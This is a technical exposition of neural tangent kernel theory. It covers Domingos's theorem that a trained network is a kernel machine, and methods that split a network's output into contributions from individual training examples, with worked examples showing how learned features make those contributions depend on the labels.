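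$\Theta$ gets its name from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at two inputs, and it measures how far a training step on one example moves the output at another. It generally changes as the parameters change, but if it stayed fixed, training to convergence would produce kernel ridge regression with $\lambda$ close to zero.

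Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, shows on a small network why width keeps it fixed. The network has one layer of $N$ neurons, and training adjusts only their incoming parameters $w_j$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad a_j=\pm1.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that each neuron applies. The tangent kernel is

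$$\Theta(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

This contains an average over $N$ randomly initialised neurons, so for large $N$ it is almost the same number in every random draw. Training also barely changes it. If each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the effect of each move on the output is scaled by another $1/\sqrt N$, then each neuron changes the output by about $1/N$, and $N$ neurons moving in a coordinated way change it by an amount of order one. The network can therefore fit its targets while every neuron, and so every term in the average, stays close to its initial value.

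Jacot and colleagues proved that the same holds for deep fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, and that this bound holds throughout training. They also trained an image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 data set, and its outputs stayed close to those of the linear version. At a given width, the approximation gets worse as the data set grows.

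Solving for the end of training gives

$$f_\infty(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i+\Bigl(f_0(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,f_0(x_i)\Bigr),\qquad w(x)=\mathbf\Theta^{-1}\boldsymbol\theta(x),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network, and $\mathbf\Theta$ and $\boldsymbol\theta(x)$ play the roles of $\mathbf K$ and $\mathbf k(x)$. The first sum is a linear smoother with label-free weights. The bracket is whatever remains of the random initial function after training has cancelled it at the training inputs, and it belongs to no example, so completeness fails. The remainder may be small near the data. With the weights of the three-point example, an untrained network that output 1 everywhere would leave only 0.07 at the query. Where all the weights are close to zero, nearly all of the initial function survives. Sutherland mentions two remedies, scaling down the initial outputs and choosing a symmetric initialisation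 that makes $f_0$ exactly zero. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different random starts also works.

If training stops early, at a time fixed in advance, the weights differ but still don't depend on the targets. The choice of loss matters more. Lee and colleagues show that a wide network also follows its linear approximation under cross-entropy, but its output is then not a linear function of the targets, so even infinite width doesn't make the weights independent of them.

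The limit also depends on how the parameters are scaled, and under other scalings the kernel changes even at infinite width. Sutherland warns that infinite-width behaviour can't explain why deep learning succeeds in practice, since a fixed kernel rules out feature learning. Gradient descent can learn some functions, including a single neuron, from a moderate number of examples, while any fixed-kernel method would need exponentially many.

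### When depth also goes to infinity

The predictions of infinitely wide networks still involve the inverse matrix, so a training example's weight may be negative and also depends on the other training examples. If that matrix were a multiple of the identity, the weights would be proportional to the similarities, as in a Nadaraya-Watson average. A very large $\lambda$ has this effect, but it also shrinks every prediction towards zero. The other way to achieve it is for the training examples to have no similarity to one another.

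Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, proved that depth can bring this about. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and take the sign of the output as the prediction. The width goes to infinity first, then the number of layers. One of their activation functions is $\phi(u)=\bigl(u^3+(\sqrt6-3)u\bigr)/\sqrt{12}$. If $z$ is the cosine similarity of the network's internal values for two inputs, each layer with this activation replaces it by $(z+z^3)/2$. For identical inputs, the similarity stays at 1. A similarity of 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31 over the first four layers, and to about 0.005 after ten. A similarity of 0.5 falls to about 0.0007 after ten layers.

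The tangent kernel behaves in much the same way. Any two distinct training examples become dissimilar relative to their similarity to themselves, so the inverse matrix approaches a multiple of the identity and drops out. The query's similarities to the examples shrink as well, but eventually at the same rate, so their ratios settle. Here an example that starts at 0.9 ends up with about eight times the weight of one that starts at 0.5. A common positive factor doesn't affect the sign of a sum, and the classifier becomes

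$$\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\frac{R(\|x-x_i\|)}{\|x-x_i\|^{\alpha}}\Bigr),\qquad \alpha=-2\,\frac{\log A'^2}{\log B'},$$

where $R$ is non-negative and bounded, and $A'$ and $B'$ are the mean slope and mean squared slope of the activation function for a standard normal input. Their preprint, *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022), contains the full proof. Dividing by the total weight wouldn't change the sign, so the network decides exactly as a Nadaraya-Watson estimator with this kernel would.

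The activation function determines which limit the network reaches. Write $A$ for its mean value on a standard normal input.

| Condition | Example | Limiting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $A=0$, $A'\neq0$ | the cubic above; tanh | Nadaraya-Watson with the kernel above |
| $A=0$, $A'=0$ | $(u^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | label of the nearest training example |
| $A\neq0$ | ReLU; sigmoid | majority label of the whole training set |

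The activation in the second row squares the similarity at each layer, so 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.03 and 0.0000000002 after five layers, and the nearest example gets all the weight. In the third row, every pair of distinct inputs becomes equally similar. ReLU, one of the most common activations, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In this limit, it gives a classifier whose prediction doesn't depend on the query. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the majority result for most cases with $A\neq0$, but it remains partly open for one borderline class of activations.

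The theorem assumes fully connected networks without bias terms (constants added at each neuron), an initial function of zero, and distinct inputs on the unit sphere with no negative coordinates. Adding bias terms can be enough to move tanh from the first row to the third. The result concerns only the sign of the output. In the first two rows, the output itself tends to zero for almost every input, so these networks are useless for regression and only the relative sizes of the contributions are meaningful.

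Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted classifiers that are consistent, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. This holds when $\alpha$ equals the dimension $d$ of the data, as it does for the cubic with $d=2$. But this choice also gives poor locality, because the number of examples at distance $r$ grows like $r^{d-1}$ while the weight of each falls like $r^{-d}$. Each doubling of the distance therefore adds about the same total weight. With a million examples spread evenly over a two-dimensional region one unit across, roughly a quarter of the weight falls on examples more than 0.1 away, even though the nearest is typically closer than 0.001. Convergence is therefore slow, with an error that falls only logarithmically in the number of examples.

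A network can be consistent without becoming a smoother. Ko and Huo (2024) proved consistency for classifiers based on wide and deep ReLU networks trained with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They analysed the classification error directly, rather than turning the network into a weighted vote of its training labels, and used the fact that a wide enough network can fit any set of points.

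## Writing a trained network as a sum over its training examples

Networks in practical use have finite width, and their tangent kernels change during training, so the fixed-kernel formulas no longer give their outputs exactly. The theorem behind Domingos's claim covers these networks too. It adds up each training example's effect on the output throughout training, using the tangent kernel at each moment.

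### Domingos's theorem

The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the parameters $\theta$ change continuously over training time $t$. Here $f_t$ is the network at time $t$, and $r_i(t)$ is minus the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the output at $x_i$. If the loss is $\tfrac12(y_i-f_t(x_i))^2$, then $r_i(t)$ is the remaining error, $y_i-f_t(x_i)$.

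The loss is a sum over examples, so the chain rule gives the velocity of the parameters as a sum of pushes, each along one example's gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(t)\,\nabla f_t(x_i).$$

The output at a query $x$ changes only because the parameters move. Its rate of change is the dot product of $\nabla f_t(x)$ with that velocity, and this is where the tangent kernel appears:

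$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i).$$

Adding up the changes from the start of training to time $T$ gives

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^T r_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

This is exact for gradient flow. Each integral is the total amount by which one example raised or lowered the output at $x$, and it can serve as that example's contribution.

Domingos then rewrites the sum as a kernel machine, a model that outputs $\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)+b$ with one coefficient per example, like the solutions in the representer theorem. To get there, he multiplies and divides each integral by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over training:

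$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,P(x,x_i),\qquad P(x,x_i)=\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt,\qquad a_i(x)=\frac{\int_0^T r_i(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}.$$

The coefficient $a_i(x)$ is an average of the example's error over training, weighted at each moment by the tangent kernel.

The initial network $f_0$ is outside the sum and is not attributed to any example. It also affects the terms inside the sum, because the errors $y_i-f_t(x_i)$ include the random starting network's mistakes, and part of each example's contribution corrects them. For a fine-tuned model, $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, so a sum over the fine-tuning examples doesn't show where the model's earlier knowledge came from. Tracing that knowledge would also require a record of the original training run.

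### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, an example has the same coefficient for every query. Here, dividing by $P(x,x_i)$ means the coefficient can differ between queries. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and an example's error is 2 in the first unit and 0 in the second. The example's tangent kernel with one query is 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and with another query it is 0 and then 1. The path kernel is 1 for both queries, but the example contributes 2 to the first query's output and nothing to the second's, so its coefficients are 2 and 0.

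The tangent kernel can also be negative, and then $a_i(x)$ is not an ordinary average. If the kernel is 1 while the error is 2, and −0.9 while the error is 1, the contribution is 1.1 and the path kernel is 0.1. The coefficient is therefore 11, although the error never exceeded 2. If the second kernel value were −1, the path kernel would be zero and the coefficient would be undefined, even though the contribution would be 1.

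Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the theorem that the coefficients depend on the query. He argues that they still act as example weights, since examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get larger coefficients. In his seminar slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he writes, "Coefficients depend on x, but only through kernels". That is correct, because the errors $r_i(t)$ are the same for every query. But the coefficients depend on the values of the query's tangent kernel with each example at every point in training, and the path kernel is only the total of those values.

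Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence of $a_i$ on $x$ "difficult to interpret" and prefer to stop at the integral, before the division. In their view, the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment, with the errors as coefficients and the current tangent kernel as the kernel. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, object that a model whose coefficients and constant term depend on the input can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine.

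If the coefficients may depend on the query in any way, any function can be written in this form. For a function $g(x)$ and a kernel that is never zero, such as the Gaussian, setting $a_1(x)=g(x)/K(x,x_1)$ and all other coefficients to zero makes $g$ a "kernel machine" with a single relevant example. An integral determines Domingos's coefficients, so they are not arbitrary in this way. That integral is the informative part of the theorem, and the resemblance to a kernel machine adds little.

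Chen and colleagues remove the coefficient's dependence on the query by moving the size of the error into the kernel and leaving only its sign as the coefficient. This requires the sign to stay the same throughout training, which it does for the logistic loss but not in general for squared error. It also makes the kernel asymmetric, because the similarity of a query to an example now depends partly on how badly the network fitted the example. They acknowledge that the result is a valid kernel only while the size of the error is constant. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use theorems about kernels, but it matters less for tracing, because a sum can be split into terms whether or not they come from a symmetric function.

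The theorem is also the basis for Domingos's claim that a network's parameters are a superposition of its training examples. In *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), an interview on the website of the Allen School, his computer science department, he illustrates this with the sum 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, which equals 3 × 21. The 5, 7 and 9 stand for training examples, and the 3 stands for a query. The network stores the examples as the single number 21, so it multiplies by the query once instead of three times.

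The analogy is exact for a linear model but holds only partly for a network. Training adds up the examples' gradients, so the total movement of the parameters is a superposition. But the query's gradient also changes during training, so the multiplier differs from term to term. If the multipliers were 3, 4 and 2, the sum would be 61, whereas multiplying the stored 21 by the final 2 would give 42. The finished network computes its output by passing the query through its layers. Evaluating the sum over examples requires the network as it was at each earlier point in training, which the final parameters don't preserve.

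### An exact sum for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches. The natural substitute for the integral is a sum over steps, with both gradients taken at the start of each step. Courtois and colleagues show that, for full-batch training of a smooth network, the error in this approximation of the output is on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For a given total training time, halving the step size therefore roughly halves the error.

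*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to random batches and common optimisers. With momentum, which carries part of each push over into later steps, the kernel compares the query's current gradient with the example's gradient at earlier times, and older pushes fade exponentially. RMSprop and Adam divide each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so the kernel has to include this rescaling. All the examples contribute to that measure, so the size of one example's push depends on the others even within a single step.

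These results hold up to an error on the order of the learning rate, and for the output averaged over all random choices of batches. Explaining a particular model requires the sum for the batches it was trained on. The proofs also assume smooth networks, and Guo and colleagues leave a rigorous extension to ReLU networks for future work. Guo and colleagues interpret the formula as a kind of memory, in which training stores information about gradients and prediction retrieves it by similarity. Like Domingos's superposition, this interpretation describes the formula better than it describes the computation a finished network performs.

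A sum over finite steps can also be exact. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, start from the fact that a single step moves the parameters in a straight line. The training gradients fix the direction and length of this line at the start of the step and play no further part until the next one. The query's gradient, however, keeps changing along the line. Averaging it over the line gives the exact change in the output:

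$$f_{s+1}(x)-f_s(x)=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i(s)\left[\int_0^1\nabla f_{s+u}(x)\,du\right]\cdot\nabla f_s(x_i),$$

where $f_{s+u}$ is the network a fraction $u$ of the way through step $s$. Adding the steps together gives the trained network exactly, as the initial network plus one kernel machine per step.

Merging these into a single kernel machine requires two more conditions. The first is that the initial output must not depend on the input. Bell and colleagues set all parameters in the final layer to zero, so that the untrained network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, every output starts at $\log(1/3)$, or about −1.10. This constant is the same for every query, though it doesn't come from any training example.

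The second condition is that the loss derivative stays constant during training. For a classifier, Bell and colleagues treat the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's outputs. The usual cross-entropy loss for an example is minus the log-probability of its correct class. Its derivative is always −1 with respect to that output and 0 with respect to the others, so every example has a fixed coefficient that depends only on its label. Squared error doesn't meet this condition, because its derivative is the error itself, which shrinks or changes sign during training.

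The changing error is still present, but it is now part of the kernel instead of the coefficient. With two classes, let $z$ be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other, and $p$ the probability it gives the correct class. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\nabla z$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor $1-p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so an example that the network already fits well still changes the parameters very little. The contributions add up to a log-probability, so their effects on the probability multiply.

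The integral makes the reconstruction more accurate in practice. Bell and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and saved its parameters after every step. Their reconstruction matched the network's predictions poorly when they took the query's gradient at only one point per step, as in the simple discrete sum, but closely when they took it at 200. On a smaller artificial problem with three classes, 100 points were enough to reproduce the network's outputs to machine precision.

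In the artificial problem, the kernel values were not proportional to the distance between the examples and the query, and some examples near class boundaries counted slightly more than the rest of their class. Bell and colleagues suggest that the network still got these examples wrong late in training. They conclude that most contributions measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. If so, an example may have a large term for a query because it helped build features that the network uses for nearly everything, rather than because it resembles the query.

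The split isn't unique either, even though it is exact. Bell and colleagues point out that one could connect the parameters before and after a step by another route, for instance by changing them one at a time, and get an equally exact formula. Suppose a model has two parameters, its output at the query is $\theta_1\theta_2$, and one step moves both parameters from 0 to 1. Example A causes all of the change in $\theta_1$, and example B causes all of the change in $\theta_2$. Along the straight line, A and B contribute 0.5 each. If $\theta_1$ moves first, the output doesn't change until $\theta_2$ moves, so A contributes 0 and B contributes 1. If $\theta_2$ moves first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 0. All three splits add up to the correct change. The differences between them shrink as the steps get smaller, so the straight line is a reasonable convention, but with large steps the contributions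 can still depend heavily on the choice of route.

### From errors to labels

Every sum so far contains an example's error, $y_i-f_t(x_i)$. After training starts, this error depends on the example's own target and on all the other examples, because they have influenced the network's current prediction $f_t(x_i)$. To get a weighted sum of targets, we also have to trace these predictions back to the training examples.

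*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) writes networks trained with squared error as sums over their training examples. It expresses the trained network as its initial output plus the change at each training step, and replaces each change with its linear approximation at the current parameters. Because the approximation is recomputed at every step, it can be used for a network whose tangent kernel changes during training.

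Let $\mathbf k_t(x)$ be the row of tangent-kernel values between the query and the training examples just before step $t$. For full-batch training, the change in the output is $\epsilon\,\mathbf k_t(x)(\mathbf y-\mathbf f_{t-1})$, where $\mathbf y$ lists the targets and $\mathbf f_{t-1}$ the current predictions on the training inputs. After the first step, the prediction is a weighted sum of the targets plus a remainder from the initial network. If the training predictions have this form at one step, substituting them into the next change gives the same form again:

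$$f_t(x)=\mathbf s_t(x)\,\mathbf y+c_t(x),\qquad \mathbf s_t(x)=\mathbf s_{t-1}(x)+\epsilon\,\mathbf k_t(x)\,(I-\mathbf S_{t-1}).$$

Here $\mathbf s_t(x)$ is the row of weights on the targets, and $\mathbf S_{t-1}$ stacks the corresponding rows for the training inputs. The remainder $c_t(x)$ follows a similar rule that starts from $f_0(x)$. The term $-\mathbf S_{t-1}$ traces the part of each error that comes from existing predictions back to the labels that shaped those predictions.

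To test the approximation, Jeffares and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer to tell threes from fives, using 1,000 MNIST images and squared error. They compared its outputs on 1,000 test images with those of the telescoping model and those of a single linear approximation around the initial parameters, which becomes exact at infinite width. For small learning rates, the telescoping model's average error was negligible, while that of the single linear approximation was orders of magnitude larger. The learning rate had to be lower for AdamW, a version of Adam, than for plain stochastic gradient descent, because AdamW takes larger steps. The test covers only a small network and an easy task, but in it the tangent kernel changed enough during training to make the fixed-kernel formula inaccurate, and updating the kernel at each step removed nearly all of the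 error.

The weights on the labels can also be used to measure how widely a prediction spreads over the training set. Jeffares and colleagues multiply the number of examples, $n$, by the average sum of squared weights. Like degrees of freedom, this measure is 1 for a plain mean and $n$ for a prediction that copies one target. They trained networks of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. On the training images, the measure kept rising with width as the networks fit each label more tightly. On test images, it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set perfectly, which means that predictions for new images relied less on large individual weights.

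These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction by adding many small decision trees, have a sum of the same form, but each tree's kernel averages over the training examples that share a leaf with the query, so its values are non-negative and sum to one. A tangent kernel's values need not meet either condition. The network's weights also depend on the labels, because the labels affect how the parameters change during training and therefore affect every later tangent kernel. For this reason, Jeffares and colleagues call the network an adaptive smoother rather than a linear one. Their weights split up the output of one training run, but in general don't show how that output would change if a label changed.

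Both methods are computationally demanding because they need gradients for the query and the training examples throughout the run. Jeffares and colleagues expect them to be impractical for extremely large networks and data sets unless someone finds further approximations.

### Two targets and three answers

The path-kernel sum and the label-weighted sum can disagree completely, even when both are exact. The simplest case is a model with a single parameter $\theta$ that ignores its input and always outputs $\theta$. It has two training targets, 1 and 3, and gradient flow starts from $\theta=0$ on the loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12(3-\theta)^2$. Then

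$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=(1-\theta)+(3-\theta)=4-2\theta,\qquad \theta(T)=2\,(1-e^{-2T}).$$

The output quickly settles at the mean, 2. The gradient of the output with respect to $\theta$ is 1, so the tangent kernel is always 1, and the path-kernel contribution of target $y_i$ is its error added up over time:

$$\int_0^T\bigl(y_i-\theta(t)\bigr)\,dt=(y_i-2)\,T+1-e^{-2T}.$$

Tracing the errors back to labels instead gives each target a weight of $(1-e^{-2T})/2$, which approaches one half.

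| Training time | Output | Path-kernel contributions of 1 and 3 | Label-weighted contributions of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.14 and 1.86 | 0.43 and 1.30 |
| 5 | 2.00 | −4.00 and 6.00 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −9.00 and 11.00 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.00 | −99.00 and 101.00 | 0.50 and 1.50 |

The deletion effects are different again. Without the target 1, the output would settle at 3, and without the target 3, it would settle at 1. The effects are therefore about −1 and +1, which add up to 0 instead of the output, 2.

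The path-kernel contributions keep growing at $\theta=2$ because one target pulls $\theta$ down with a force of 1 and the other pulls it up with the same force. The pulls cancel, so $\theta$ doesn't move, but each pull still adds to its own target's contribution. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, describe a similar problem in the path kernel itself. If training converges early, the rest of training adds almost identical tangent kernels, which can outweigh those from when the model was learning.

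The growth stops if the model can fit every target, because all the errors go to zero. For squared error, a fixed tangent kernel and an initial output of zero, the path-kernel contributions then converge to the representer terms of kernel ridge regression with $\lambda=0$, and the label-weighted contributions converge to $w_iy_i$. The two sums therefore disagree in the same way as the two splits of the kernel ridge prediction in the three-point example.

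A penalty on the parameters also stops the growth, but the resulting contributions depend heavily on the penalty's strength. Chen and colleagues show that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the last layer makes older pushes fade like $e^{-\lambda(T-t)}$, and the initial network fades at the same rate. In the two-target model, adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss with $\lambda=0.1$ moves the final output only from 2 to 1.90, and the path-kernel contributions settle at −9.05 and 10.95. With $\lambda=1$, the contributions settle at −0.33 and 1.67, and the output at 1.33. A payment scheme based on these contributions would therefore depend on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons.

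The path-kernel contributions may still be useful for finding examples that push the model in the opposite direction from the rest of the data. For dividing an output among the training examples, the label-weighted contributions look more sensible here, since they don't depend on how long training continued after the model had converged. But the weights on the labels don't depend on the labels themselves because this model's gradient is constant, and this independence isn't guaranteed for most networks.

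### What holds for every model

Domingos's theorem shows that the output of a network trained by gradient flow is the sum of the initial network's output, a contribution from each training example, and the effect of any penalty on the parameters. A developer with a full record of the run can compute each example's total contribution. This comes close to completeness in a loose sense, though the contributions are sums of errors and not yet weighted targets.

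The theorem cannot show that networks predict by finding similar examples, because it also holds for models that don't. It applies to the two-target model, which treats all inputs alike. It also applies both to a network that has memorised random labels and to one that has learned features which work well on new data. In the interview, Domingos infers from the theorem that deep networks do little representation learning. That doesn't follow, because feature learning would change the tangent kernel during training, and the theorem allows the kernel to change in any way. Whether the kernel does change, and by how much, has to be measured.

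*Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), a blog post that works through the proof, still draws the broad conclusion that networks behave as kernel machines whether or not they learn features. Its title uses "kernel ridge regression" loosely, for the whole family of kernel methods, as a footnote explains. The difference matters for tracing because ridge regression with a fixed kernel has weights that don't depend on the labels and an exact formula for the effect of deleting a training example, but the theorem provides neither for a network whose kernel changes.

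The identity also does not predict what the network would output if an example were removed. Its terms describe one training run, and removing an example produces a different run, in which the other examples have different errors and usually different gradients. In the two-target model at time 5, retraining without the first target gives an output of about 3, whereas subtracting that target's contribution of −4 from the original output of 2 gives 6. The two results differ because the remaining target contributes 6 in the original run but only about 3 when the first target is not pushing the output down.

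## Learned features make the weights depend on every label

When a network's tangent kernel changes during training, relabelling one example can change the weights of all the others in a prediction. Calculating the effect of relabelling from the original weights can therefore give the wrong answer, even if those weights are exact.

### Two terms in the label sensitivity

Leave aside the remainder from the untrained network, and write the prediction as a weighted sum whose weights may depend on the whole list of targets $\mathbf y$:

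$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x,\mathbf y)\,y_i.$$

Differentiating with respect to one target gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dy_j}=s_j(x,\mathbf y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\frac{\partial s_i(x,\mathbf y)}{\partial y_j}.$$

The direct term, $s_j$, is the weight in the table. The sum is the reweighting term, which measures how the label of example $j$ affects what the model treats as similar to the query. In a linear smoother, the reweighting term is zero. When cross-validation chose the bandwidth of a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, the term was small because the labels could affect the weights only through that one number. In a network, the labels can affect the weights through every parameter.

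For a change of any size, from $\mathbf y$ to $\mathbf y'$, the same split is exact:

$$f'(x)-f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x,\mathbf y)\,(y_i'-y_i)+\sum_i\bigl[s_i(x,\mathbf y')-s_i(x,\mathbf y)\bigr]\,y_i'.$$

### A label with no weight that decides the answer

The reweighting term can account for the whole effect. For example, suppose a nearest-neighbour rule has four training points and compares inputs by only one of their two coordinates. It uses the coordinate that gives fewer errors when predicting each training label from the nearest other point, or the second coordinate if they tie.

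| Point | Coordinates | Label | Nearest by first coordinate | Nearest by second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | 0 | Q | R |
| Q | (1, 10) | 0 | P | S |
| R | (10, 1) | 1 | S | P |
| S | (11, 11) | 1 | R | Q |

The first coordinate makes no errors and the second makes four, so the rule uses the first. At the query (0.4, 0.9), the nearest point is P, and the answer is 0.

If the label of S is changed to 0, each coordinate makes two errors, and the rule breaks the tie by choosing the second. The nearest point to the query is then R, so the prediction is 1. S has zero weight both before and after the change, yet lowering its label raises the prediction. In the exact split, the first sum is 0, and the second is 1 because all the weight moves from P to R. Changing the label of Q from 0 to 1 instead would also flip the prediction, although Q has no weight either.

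Suppose that the correct label of S is 1 but someone recorded it as 0. An engineer who looks up the weights behind the wrong answer finds only R, whose label is correct. Deleting S would restore the answer 0, so a deletion test would find the faulty example. But a deletion test can also miss an example whose label matters. If all four labels are correct, removing S leaves the first coordinate with one error and the second with three, so the answer stays 0. S also has no weight in this case, even though changing its label would change the answer.

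### How labels enter a network's similarities

Networks don't usually switch between coordinates so abruptly, but gradient descent can produce a smooth version of the same switch. A model with two parameters, $f(x)=u^2x_1+v^2x_2$, shows this when trained on one example with input (2, 1). Both parameters start at 0.01, and training follows gradient flow on squared error. Because the example's first coordinate is twice as large as its second, $u^2$ grows by the square of the factor by which $v^2$ grows. With a target of 1, $u^2$ ends at about 0.496 and $v^2$ at about 0.007.

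At the query (0, 1), the prediction is therefore 0.007. If the tangent kernel had kept its initial value, the example's weight there would have been 0.2. Training cut it to 0.007 by making the model rely almost entirely on the first coordinate. A larger target strengthens that reliance, so doubling the target raises the prediction only to 0.010, whereas a constant weight would have given 0.014. The label sensitivity at a target of 1 is about 0.0035, the sum of a direct term of 0.0070 and a reweighting term of about −0.0035.

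In some networks, one can see the labels in the kernel itself. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study a linear network with one hidden layer that starts from small parameters. After a short time, its outputs on the training inputs have the form $c\,\mathbf v$, where $c$ is a number and $\mathbf v$ has one entry per example, and its tangent kernel is

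$$\Theta(x_i,x_j)=c^2\,x_i\cdot x_j+v_iv_j.$$

Once the network fits the targets, $v_i=y_i/c$, and the last term becomes $y_iy_j/c^2$. Examples whose targets have the same sign become more similar, and examples whose targets have opposite signs become less similar. For two perpendicular inputs of length one, the similarity starts near 0. It ends at a third of each input's similarity to itself if both targets are 1, and at minus a third if they are 1 and −1.

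*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the first training step moves the representation of every input $x$ in a hidden layer in nearly the same direction, by an amount $F(x)$. The similarity of $x$ and $x'$ in that layer therefore gains a term proportional to $F(x)F(x')$. If the network's output starts at zero, $F(x)$ is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$, which contains every label.

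The weights can be independent of the labels even when the kernel depends on them. In the linear network with two perpendicular inputs, the trained network's output at $x_1+x_2$ is $y_1+y_2$ whatever the targets are, so both weights are 1 and the reweighting term is zero. The changes in the kernel cancel because the network can only represent linear functions and fits both targets exactly. They don't cancel in the two-parameter model above, and they generally don't in nonlinear networks. A changing kernel is therefore a sign that the direct term may be misleading, but it doesn't show by how much.

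### How far the kernel moves in practice

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made the standard early measurements in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They computed the table of tangent-kernel values between examples at two moments in training and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two tables. This kernel distance is zero if all entries grow by the same factor, so it measures changes in relative similarity.

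Their main experiments used ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then more slowly, but never stopped changing. To test how much this mattered, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally, froze its tangent kernel, and continued training with the frozen kernel. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of the kernel at initialisation. It took 30 to 90 epochs of normal training before the frozen kernel matched a network trained normally for all 200.

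They also split one network into two copies and trained each on its own random sequence of batches. The earlier the split, the further apart the copies' final kernels were. So even with identical data and labels, the order of the batches in the first few epochs can affect which examples a network treats as similar. An attribution for one training run therefore may not hold for another.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tested the view that the kernel is effectively fixed during the slow later phase. They trained three image classifiers, ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fast phase lasted for about 2,000 training steps. After that, the kernel's distance from any later reference point rose and then levelled off, so it kept moving but within a narrow region. When they froze the kernel at different times and trained to step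 10,000, freezing it later generally gave higher test accuracy, even beyond step 2,000, so the later movement was still useful. They also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing with no clear division into phases.

Kernel distance doesn't show whether the movement has anything to do with the labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how well the kernel agrees with the targets, using

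$$\frac{\mathbf y^\top\mathbf\Theta\,\mathbf y}{\|\mathbf y\|^2\,\|\mathbf\Theta\|_F},$$

where $\|\mathbf\Theta\|_F$ is the overall size of the kernel table. With targets of +1 and −1, the score is high when images in the same class are similar to one another and dissimilar to the other class. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. In both networks, alignment rose during training, and larger learning rates led to higher final alignment even though they stopped every run at roughly the same loss.

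Most of the rise in alignment came in short bursts while the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature) was falling. In the fully connected network, alignment grew by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step in these periods, but changed by −0.0014 to 0.0003 per step when sharpness was rising. Two networks that fit the same labels equally well can therefore have kernels that reflect the labels to different degrees, depending on the learning rate.

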